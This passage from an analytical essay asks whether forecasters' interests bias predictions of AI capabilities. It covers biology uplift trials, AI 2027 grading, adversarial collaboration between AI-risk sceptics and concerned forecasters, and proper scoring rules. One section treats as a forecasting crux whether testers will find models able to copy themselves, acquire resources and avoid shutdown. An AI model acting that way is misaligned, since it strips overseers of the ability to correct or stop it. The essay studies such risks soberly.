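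An experiment like the one on forensic experts would avoid the shortage of crossings. Researchers could give biologists the same file of test results, tell each one at random that a developer, a campaign group or a neutral body had hired them, and ask for a crossing date. If the experts' dates had a standard deviation of 18 months, detecting a six-month gap between any two groups would take about 141 people in each, or 423 in total. Finding that many qualified people could be difficult. Otzipka and Volbert wanted 206 participants but had to lower their target after 78 volunteers failed a two-question test of basic knowledge.

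## Do errors in AI capability forecasts follow the forecasters' interests?

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from forecasts whose outcomes are now known. The few available records don't fit well with the idea that forecasters' interests caused most of the errors. If they had, people whose work depends on AI danger would usually have expected dangerous abilities too early, and people with nothing to gain would have been about right.

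### Novices in a virology laboratory

One set of forecasts concerned uplift itself. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025 without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete a series of tasks without human guidance. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

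The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, collected predictions of the result at the request of Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives each group's median forecast of how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

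| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts have the clearest stake in a high forecast, because their field gets more attention from funders and governments when AI seems to make biological threats worse. If stakes had caused the errors, biosecurity experts should have made the largest ones. Virologists made the largest errors, even though their incentives are mixed, since alarm about AI and viruses could bring them more funding but also tighter rules for their laboratories.

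These differences could be due to chance. Parry and colleagues found none of them statistically significant. The closest was the gap between the virologists' forecasts for the AI group and everyone else's (*p* = 0.065). With 17 virologists, the study could have detected only a large gap. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups came out in the same order more than 75% of the time, so the order is probably real but far from certain.

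The trial's result is also uncertain, because only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the core tasks. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13% with AI and from 3% to 15% without it. Forecasts of 27% or 40% for the AI group were clearly too high, but either the superforecasters' 8% or the full sample's 12% may have been right for the group without AI.

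It is harder to tell whether the forecasters overrated AI's help or only the novices' ability. The ratio of the median forecast success rate with AI to the median without it was about 2.3 for the full sample, 2 for the superforecasters and only 1.3 for the virologists. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' ratio was closest to this estimate, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed.

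The virologists' main mistake was thinking that nearly a third of beginners would succeed using only the internet. People who have done a procedure hundreds of times may forget how hard it is to learn, which would explain the virologists' mistake even if they had no stake in AI.

AI did seem to help the novices make progress. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group (*p* = 0.059). Forecasters who expected substantial uplift would have looked more accurate if the question had been about growing cells.

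Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3% among all 77 forecasters and 0.18% among the 15 who had predicted the trial best. Answers varied widely within both groups, so forecasters who gave an outbreak a higher chance weren't clearly worse at predicting the trial.

### A virology test that AI passed early

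Biosecurity specialists had made the opposite mistake about a written test. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, a few months after they answered.

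The experts' interests should have biased them towards early dates. The median expert thought that AI this capable would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, so anyone who wanted the danger to look urgent had an incentive to predict that AI would soon pass the test.

The specialists gave late dates for the test, which understated the danger, but high success rates for the novices, which overstated it. Neither a wish to exaggerate the danger nor a wish to play it down easily explains both mistakes.

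A single misjudgement could produce both errors. Suppose a biologist thinks that answering troubleshooting questions is almost as hard as doing the laboratory work. She will expect AI to struggle with the questions for years. Once AI can answer them, she will expect a novice using it to do well in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against this assumption because written tests leave out the manual skill that experiments require and don't show whether beginners can get useful answers from a model.

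This explanation is an inference that neither study tested. The two groups of forecasters may have had few members in common. The people who predicted the trial answered after o3's result was public, so some may have raised their forecasts too far because AI had just surprised them.

### Generalists with little at stake

Superforecasters have no careers in AI or biosecurity to protect, and they forecast the results of the Active Site trial most accurately. That fits the idea that having a stake in the outcome causes errors, but their record on AI progress doesn't. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a 172-question forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions that now have answers.

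Four of these questions were about AI. Three concerned scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists had given 24.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and specialists 8.6%.

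Specialists also expected more progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but in that field their higher expectations made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and specialists 600,000.

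Specialists may expect too much of their own fields because they benefit when those fields look important. Selection could have the same effect, since people rarely devote a career to a technology they expect to stall. Or the difference may come from the superforecasters, who could have a habit of expecting little change. That habit would have helped them on climate technology and the laboratory trial but hurt them on AI benchmarks. It could explain their record even if having no stake in a field doesn't make people more accurate.

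Overall, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was also unrelated to the probabilities they gave to long-term catastrophes. The four AI questions provide less evidence than four independent questions would, because one unexpected advance in AI could have led forecasters to underestimate progress on all of them.

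Experts still underestimated progress when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026, both groups expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months earlier.

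### Does the employer matter?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which covers the first three rounds of the institute's survey of experts, found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. The comparison is a rough one, but if working in industry strongly biased people's forecasts in one direction, the industry professionals' forecasts should have differed from those of the other groups.

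An industry job is a poor measure of a forecaster's financial stake. Two employees of the same company may own very different amounts of its shares, and a university economist may own some too. Opposite biases could also cancel out in a group's average. Because many of the forecasts were for 2030 or later, the comparison can show whether the groups agree, but not yet which is right.

The leaders of AI companies expect much faster progress than the panel's median expert. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

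AI company leaders' forecasts of rapid progress fit their financial interests, but another possible explanation is that people who already expected rapid progress were more likely to found AI companies. The leaders expect faster progress than the panel does, but that doesn't show they are wrong, since the panel has underestimated progress on benchmarks.

A forecast with a near date can be checked soon. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined this prediction in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* It had to define "powerful AI" more precisely before putting the chance at about 6%. A safety organisation might benefit from agreeing that powerful AI was close, so Redwood's scepticism may have gone against its interest.

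### Allowing too much for a developer's stake

Forecasters can also go wrong by overcorrecting for someone else's interests. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* graded their answers. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have extremely bad consequences, and half expected such AI by 2030.

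If worrying about AI made people exaggerate its progress, this group should have predicted faster progress than actually occurred. Its median forecasts for five benchmarks were almost exactly right on two, too high on one and too low on two. The largest error was on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, where respondents predicted a top score of 62% and the best model reached 82%. People who expected such AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

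According to Epoch AI, many respondents thought developers would be reluctant to report high Cybench scores because evidence of hacking ability would bring more scrutiny. That was a reasonable guess, but the respondents gave it too much weight. Their forecasts would probably have been better if they had paid more attention to how fast scores were rising.

Epoch AI thinks the same reasoning contributed a little to an error about OpenAI's biology threshold. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Medium to High in 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI attributes most of the error to respondents underestimating how much models would help non-experts.

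But the outcome of this question depended on OpenAI's decision. The company first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, while participants in the Active Site trial were working in the laboratory with that summer's models. The participants completed no more of the core work with AI than without it. The forecasters may therefore have been roughly right about novices and wrong about what OpenAI would decide. The trial can't confirm this, because Epoch AI thinks the model that met the standard was GPT-5.2, which is newer than the models in the trial.

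Epoch AI supports its interpretation with the earlier finding that biologists and superforecasters had predicted much slower AI progress than occurred. But that finding was about AI's score on the virology test, and the Active Site trial shows why a score can't replace a measurement of uplift.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has a clearer interest in early dates than most of the respondents to these surveys, because a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within three years attracts attention to the group and its cause. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, a development that the scenario places 20 months after its start would take about 31 months.

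The scenario was too fast on some measures and slightly too slow on others. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model actually reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

Authors who grade their own predictions can easily make them look more accurate than they were. Across the 15 predictions, median progress was 84% of the expected pace. The authors instead took averages by category, which gave about 65%, because seven of the predictions were about computing power and they thought the median gave that topic too much weight. If they had wanted to make their predictions look more accurate, they would have reported the 84%.

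Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used a figure of about 75%. The project had also stopped counting expired predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. This excluded the disappointing SWE-bench result, so the rise from 65% to about 75% doesn't necessarily mean that AI was catching up with the scenario.

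AI's speedup of software research also scored low, at only 17% of the predicted pace in the first grading. One of the scenario's authors explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mainly because they now thought AI had been helping less when the scenario began. The scenario had predicted that AI would make this research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was also 1.9, although it measured the growth of benchmark scores, and AI did not cause all of the acceleration. The prediction looked much too early in the first grading but may therefore turn out to be close.

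The authors graded their prediction about biological weapons more generously. They judged it on track because OpenAI had moved to High and Anthropic to ASL-3. Anthropic's step was only precautionary, so it is weaker evidence than the grade suggests.

The scenario's dates were also earlier than some of its authors expected. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The scenario has an AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027, while Lifland's own median was 2030. Grading the scenario as Lifland's forecast would therefore make him look more alarmist than he was, by about three years.

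The authors also moved their dates later during 2025, as progress fell behind the scenario. People determined to keep the danger looking close might have explained the delay away. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen assumptions for their newer forecasts that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose their assumptions before looking at the results, but Lifland looked at the output of a simplified model before setting some of his figures. Disclosing this doesn't remove the possible bias, but it helps other researchers see which assumptions to check.

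### Shared mistakes can hide a stake

Experts and generalists made many of the same mistakes despite having different interests. Both groups' forecasts for the virology test were years too late, and both overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. A shared misjudgement is a better explanation for these errors than an interest that only some of the forecasters had.

An error shared by all forecasters can also hide the effect of one forecaster's interests. Suppose an unexpected breakthrough makes every honest forecast of when AI will reach a dangerous capability five years too late. A campaigner whose interests pull her forecast a year earlier will be only four years too late, so her bias will make her look more accurate than everyone else. The biosecurity experts' dates for the virology test were too late, but the experts may still have been biased towards early dates. Any such bias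 was smaller than the error in the other direction.

Differences between groups are more informative, but they are small compared with the effect of how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked a random half for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, such as 50%, and the other half for the chance by a given year. The first group's answers gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's gave a 50% chance within 34.

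The definition mattered even more. With both versions combined, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

A survey organiser who preferred an early date could get one by choosing a question that tends to produce early answers, even if every respondent was impartial. Grace and colleagues had funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI safety. But they assigned the versions of the question at random and published the difference in answers, so it is hard to argue that they picked a question to please their funders.

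These comparisons measure a forecaster's stake at best indirectly, through occupation, employer or opinions about AI. None of them compares a forecaster's errors with what that person stood to gain, such as the value of their shares or how much of their income depended on AI seeming dangerous. A virologist in the Active Site survey who advised a biosecurity charity would still have been counted simply as a virologist, and a superforecaster who owned Nvidia shares would have been counted as a generalist with nothing at stake.

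## Does adversarial collaboration settle disputes between forecasters?

Surveys can show that forecasters disagree, but they don't require respondents to agree on what would change their minds. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and decide beforehand what result would count for each side. A neutral arbiter usually helps them choose the tests, and they publish the results regardless of which side the results favour. If a stake has led one forecaster to overlook awkward evidence, an opponent with the opposite stake has an incentive to point it out.

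### An experiment about Linda

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration as an alternative to hostile exchanges of papers. In 2001 he published an early example with Ralph Hertwig, his opponent, and Barbara Mellers, the arbiter. They studied a puzzle about an outspoken woman called Linda who cares about social justice. Many people say that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers asked about numbers of women instead of probabilities and worded the question less ambiguously, while Kahneman expected it to persist.

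They agreed on a series of experiments and ran them with Mellers. The results didn't clearly favor either man. Both accepted the data but interpreted it differently.

### Months of persuasion in 2022

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on threats to humanity, held from June to October 2022, participants worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither the experts nor the superforecasters persuaded the other group much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to extinction from other causes, such as nuclear weapons, but the difference was much larger for AI.

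Rewarding people for persuading others doesn't give anyone a reason to change their own mind. Critics had other explanations. Some doubted that the AI experts knew much about machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander thought a couple of months of discussion was too little time to absorb an unfamiliar argument while also answering a dozen other questions.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

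The institute designed a smaller project to test these explanations. It recruited 11 "sceptics" who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Such a catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The institute began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

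The groups worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. In this project, a crux was a question whose answer could be expected to change people's forecasts of catastrophe a lot, whether it moved the two groups closer together or further apart. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, most of them about events before 2030.

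The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the gap remained. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long chains of theory. Sceptics could explain why it might be difficult to make AI safe and why competition might make developers careless. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place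 and "strong" in another. "Moderate" is more accurate, because the organisers judged the summaries themselves and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

The discussions did expose some weak reasoning. One sceptic, who had put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100 million, thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upwards. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability later should raise it now, so the sceptic raised the forecast tenfold, to one in 10 million.

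### What is a crux worth?

A crux is valuable to a forecaster if its answer could change her forecast a lot and she is unsure what the answer will be. Suppose she puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and the probability of a "yes" answer to the crux at 35%, and would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28% if the answer were yes. To be consistent, she must lower that forecast to 15.7% if the answer is no, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the first three probabilities and calculated the fourth.

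They then calculated the value of the information:

value = *P*(*C*) × *D*(*P*(*U* if yes), *P*(*U*)) + *P*(not *C*) × *D*(*P*(*U* if no), *P*(*U*))

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

*D* measures how far the answer would move the forecast from *q* to *p*, and is zero if the forecast wouldn't change. With base-10 logarithms, the crux in this example scores 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217, so the crux provides about 2% of the information she lacks. The concerned group's best questions for 2030 were about as informative as this crux.

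Rosenberg and colleagues estimated whether learning the answer to a crux would bring two forecasters closer together. For each of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, they compared the current gap between the two forecasts with the gap the pair could expect once the answer was known. The crux expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows the forecasts of the median pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

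| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael also disagree about how likely testers are to find the abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. They measured the gap with a two-way version of *D* and expected the crux to remove 5.35% of the disagreement, which they convert to 1.2 of the 22.7 points. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives an expected gap of 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, so by this similar estimate the crux closes about one point.

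If testers found the abilities, Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, so their disagreement would grow. It would shrink only if 2030 passed without such a finding and Yael became less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly to the finding than Blake, raising their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance that testers would find the abilities.

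Two versions of this question were the best cruxes for narrowing the gap in 49 of the 121 pairs of forecasters, far more than any other question. Sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated, and the concerned group thought that years without such a demonstration would be reassuring. But the answer depends on how testers, who have their own stakes, interpret the question. One tester might count a model as able to avoid shutdown if it rents computers from several companies and runs a copy on each, while a stricter tester might require it to break into a secure computing centre.

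### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

A crux that resolves in 2030 leaves 70 years in which a catastrophe could still happen. The sceptics' forecasts were also so low that they couldn't coherently expect to change them much. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can coherently give at most a 10% chance to ever raising it to 1%. The participants may have missed a better crux, and nobody asked how they would react if several cruxes came out the same way.

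The project was more successful at identifying what the groups disagreed about. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, compared with 30% for the median sceptic. Before 2100, the figures were 35% and 7.6%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

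People may also not react to a crux as they say they will. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts during the project because of new political attention to AI. Agreeing on what would change someone's mind is also of little use if the answer depends on how long that person thinks about it. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on a question about two AI disasters, the second worse than the first, their median forecast of an existential catastrophe if both happened was 37%. When the organisers asked them to spend about an hour on it, the median was 17%.

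### Did motivated reasoning keep them apart?

When people understand each other's arguments and still disagree, motivated reasoning could be the cause. Safety researchers might lose status if the danger proved small, and superforecasters might be reluctant to abandon forecasts they had staked their reputations on. But the groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often wiped out others. Two impartial people who started from these assumptions could discuss AI for eight weeks and still disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure participants' personal stakes in the answer, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

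Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the median sceptic would learn most from whether superforecasters became more worried about AI. The median concerned participant would learn most from whether prominent researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI act as people intend, became less worried. Those researchers' views would not change the median sceptic's forecast at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence than that they would follow their peers out of loyalty, though some might do so to keep their standing in the group.

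The organisers also chose people for their convictions. Leaving out everyone in the middle made the disagreement easier to study, but the 22.7-point gap can't be taken as typical of forecasters. Open Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety work, was to supply the panel that would decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. A dispute about money or regulation would need a more independent arbiter, though this arrangement doesn't show that Open Philanthropy influenced anyone's forecast.

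Adversarial collaboration works best against one-sided searches for evidence. Mara looked for leaked test questions and stopped when she had a date she liked. An opponent would have made her also look for abilities the tests had missed. The method is less effective against strategic misreporting, because a forecaster who is lying can insist on a test that he privately expects to favour him. It does nothing about selection effects unless the organisers choose participants carefully.

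In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for outsiders to attack the assumptions of influential models of AI progress, and argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They disclose that language models, made by companies with a stake in such forecasts, did most of the drafting. An adversarial collaboration can still use what developers' employees know about unreleased models, while letting an opponent challenge it.

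### Near-term thresholds are easier

Forecasters who disagree about whether AI will cross a threshold in the next year or two can find a crux much closer to the outcome. Mara's two colleagues saw the same test scores but disagreed about whether a model needed 70 or 90 points to help a novice. Suppose the one who joined the campaign group now gives an 80% chance that models will cross the threshold within a year, while the one who stayed gives 20%. They agree to a trial in which novices use a model that scores 70.

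The campaigner thinks there is a 75% chance that the trial will show a clear benefit, and would move their forecast to 95% if it did and 35% if it didn't. The company's forecaster puts the chance of a clear benefit at 10%, and would move to 92% or 12%. The 60-point gap between their forecasts would shrink to 3 points after a positive result and 23 after a negative one. Combining their odds as before gives a 37% chance of a positive result, so they should expect the trial to narrow the gap to about 16 points. That would close nearly three-quarters of their disagreement, compared with about a twentieth for Blake and Yael.

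These figures are invented, and they apply only if both forecasters would accept the result. In practice, the loser could object that the novices had too little training or that a newer model would have done better. The two sides would have to address such objections before the trial.

### A collaboration on a threshold date

A developer and a campaign group could set up such a collaboration on the threshold for helping novices make biological weapons. Each would nominate a pool of staff forecasters, and the arbiter would draw three from each pool at random, so neither side could send only its firmest believers.

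The parties would replace the word "meaningful" in the threshold with a measurable result on harmless laboratory tasks. In the Active Site trial, about 5% of novices completed the core tasks. The parties might agree that a model crosses the threshold if it raises the success rate to 15%, with novices who have the internet but no AI as the comparison group. A trial would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase, nearly twice as many as Active Site had. The forecasters would give the probability that a model crosses the threshold within 12 months and within 24. A new trial at each date, using the best model then available, would check their forecasts.

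Everyone would start from the same file of the developer's test results. The campaigners would look for abilities that the developer had failed to draw out, and the developer's staff would look for leaked questions. Both groups would correct the scores before anyone made a forecast. Each forecaster would write down how a positive, negative or inconclusive trial would change their view of later models.

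The arbiter could be a medical statistician whom neither side had ever paid and either side could veto. She would assign the novices at random, hold the data and publish the results within three months of each trial. A biosecurity reviewer could remove dangerous details but not the success rates. If either side withdrew, she would publish the withdrawal, the forecasts and any results so far.

The developer would still choose the novices' models and could keep its strongest one out of the trial. The contract would therefore have to cover unreleased models and let the arbiter inspect the developer's internal test scores. A developer with a lot to lose from a positive result might refuse to sign.

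## Do registered and scored forecasts restrain bias?

A developer that refuses to work with its critics can still register its own forecasts. A forecaster registers a forecast by recording it, with its date and a rule for judging the outcome, before anyone knows the outcome. She can't quietly change the date or the rule afterwards.

### What the record must fix

Suppose Mara forecasts whether her company's models will help novices. On 4 January 2027, she files the forecast with a public registry that timestamps it and allows no edits.

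| Item | Mara's entry |
|---|---|
| Models | The most capable general-purpose model that her company has finished training by 30 June 2027, released or not, with its safety filters off |
| Test | A randomised trial on harmless laboratory tasks, with 140 novices using the model and the internet and 140 using only the internet. The threshold counts as crossed if at least 15% of the AI group finish the core tasks and their lead over the other group is statistically significant |
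| Date | The trial must finish by 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | 30% |
| Judge | A named medical statistician whom the company has never paid |
| If the company withdraws the test | The judge decides from the company's internal test scores. If the company withholds those, the threshold counts as crossed |

If the first entry read only "our models", the company could test an old one. The last entry counts missing evidence as a crossing because a company that dislikes how a trial is going can usually find a reason to cancel it. Mara's company wants a late crossing, so this rule gives it a reason to finish the trial.

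The 30% is Mara's probability of a positive trial. Her probability that the model has the ability should be a little higher, because a trial of this size would miss the ability in about one in five models that have it.

### The Brier score

The usual way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score. Let *r* be the probability that Mara reports, and let *o* be 1 if the crossing happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her penalty is (*r* − *o*)². A report of 30% gives her a penalty of 0.09 if there is no crossing and 0.49 if there is.

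Now let *p* be the probability that she actually believes. The penalty she expects is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term depends only on her belief, so she can't change it. The term before it is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so she minimises her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. If *p* = 0.30, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports 30%, 0.22 if she reports 20%, and 0.30 if she reports zero. If her employer cuts her pay in proportion to the penalty, honesty also maximises her expected pay. A grading rule under which honest reporting minimises the expected penalty is called a proper scoring rule.

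### Adding a stake

This argument assumes that Mara cares only about her score. Suppose she also gains or loses *s* for each unit of probability she reports, and that the score is worth *k* to her. Her payoff is then

*s·r* − *k*(*r* − *o*)²

On average this comes to *s·r* − *k*(*r* − *p*)² − *kp*(1 − *p*). Setting the slope with respect to *r* to zero gives *s* − 2*k*(*r* − *p*) = 0, so her best report is

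*r* = *p* + *s*/(2*k*)

If *p* = 0.30 and *s* = −0.2*k*, she reports 0.30 − 0.10, or 20%. If *k* is $10,000 and *s* is −$2,000, she loses $20 for every percentage point she reports. Lowering her report from 30% to 20% saves her $200 and adds $100 to her expected penalty. Lowering it to 10% would save another $200 but add another $300 to the penalty, so she stops at 20%.

The scoring restrains Mara only if the penalty is large relative to her stake. To keep the distortion to one percentage point, *k* must be 50 times *s*. If the difference between forecasting 0% and 100% were worth $1 million to her through her shares, the scoring would have to put $50 million at risk, which no employee could pay.

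A cheaper approach is to cancel the forecaster's stake. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall. The mayor will hire the hall if rain is likely, so the forecaster has a reason to predict rain. Boutilier shows that the mayor can restore honesty by paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. In Mara's case, someone would pay her $20 for each percentage point she reports. But the payer has to know the stake. If she actually loses $30 a point, the payment leaves $10 a point uncovered and she reports 25%. Boutilier proves that a payer who is unsure of the stake can't in general guarantee honesty, but can limit how far the expert's report departs from the expert's true belief.

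A forecaster's stakes may also change all at once at a threshold. If Mara's company starts building expensive safeguards as soon as her forecast reaches 25%, she can prevent that by reporting 24%. With *k* at $10,000, this costs her only $36 in expected score if she believes the probability is 30%, but about $1,300 if she believes it is 60%. The temptation is therefore greatest when her honest forecast is just over the threshold, and Boutilier suggests making the penalty rise most steeply there.

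A score can't reveal motivated reasoning, because Mara would report her biased belief in good faith. Scoring can still help if she checks for abilities her team missed to avoid a bad score, or if she learns from a run of bad scores that her predicted dates tend to be too late. Both depend on her caring about the score and getting it soon enough to learn from it.

### Heart trials before and after registration

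Since about 2000, researchers running large American medical trials have had to register in advance the primary outcome, the single result used to judge the treatment. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

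Registration could have caused the drop by making it harder for researchers to choose their main result after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than the primary outcome. If they hadn't had to declare a primary outcome, they might have been able to present that measure as the main result, and the later record could then have looked much like the earlier one.

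Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the fall in good results. About 60% of the trials in each period used placebos, so the fall wasn't due to later trials comparing drugs with other effective treatments instead. Industry support doesn't explain it either, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some, which should have made good results more common. They also doubted that later trials had fewer good drugs to test, because nearly all the treatments had already done well enough in earlier studies to win approval.

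Kaplan and Irvin found it harder to rule out the possibility that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become more involved in designing trials, and reporting standards had tightened in other ways at about the same time. They therefore declined to say that registration caused the change.

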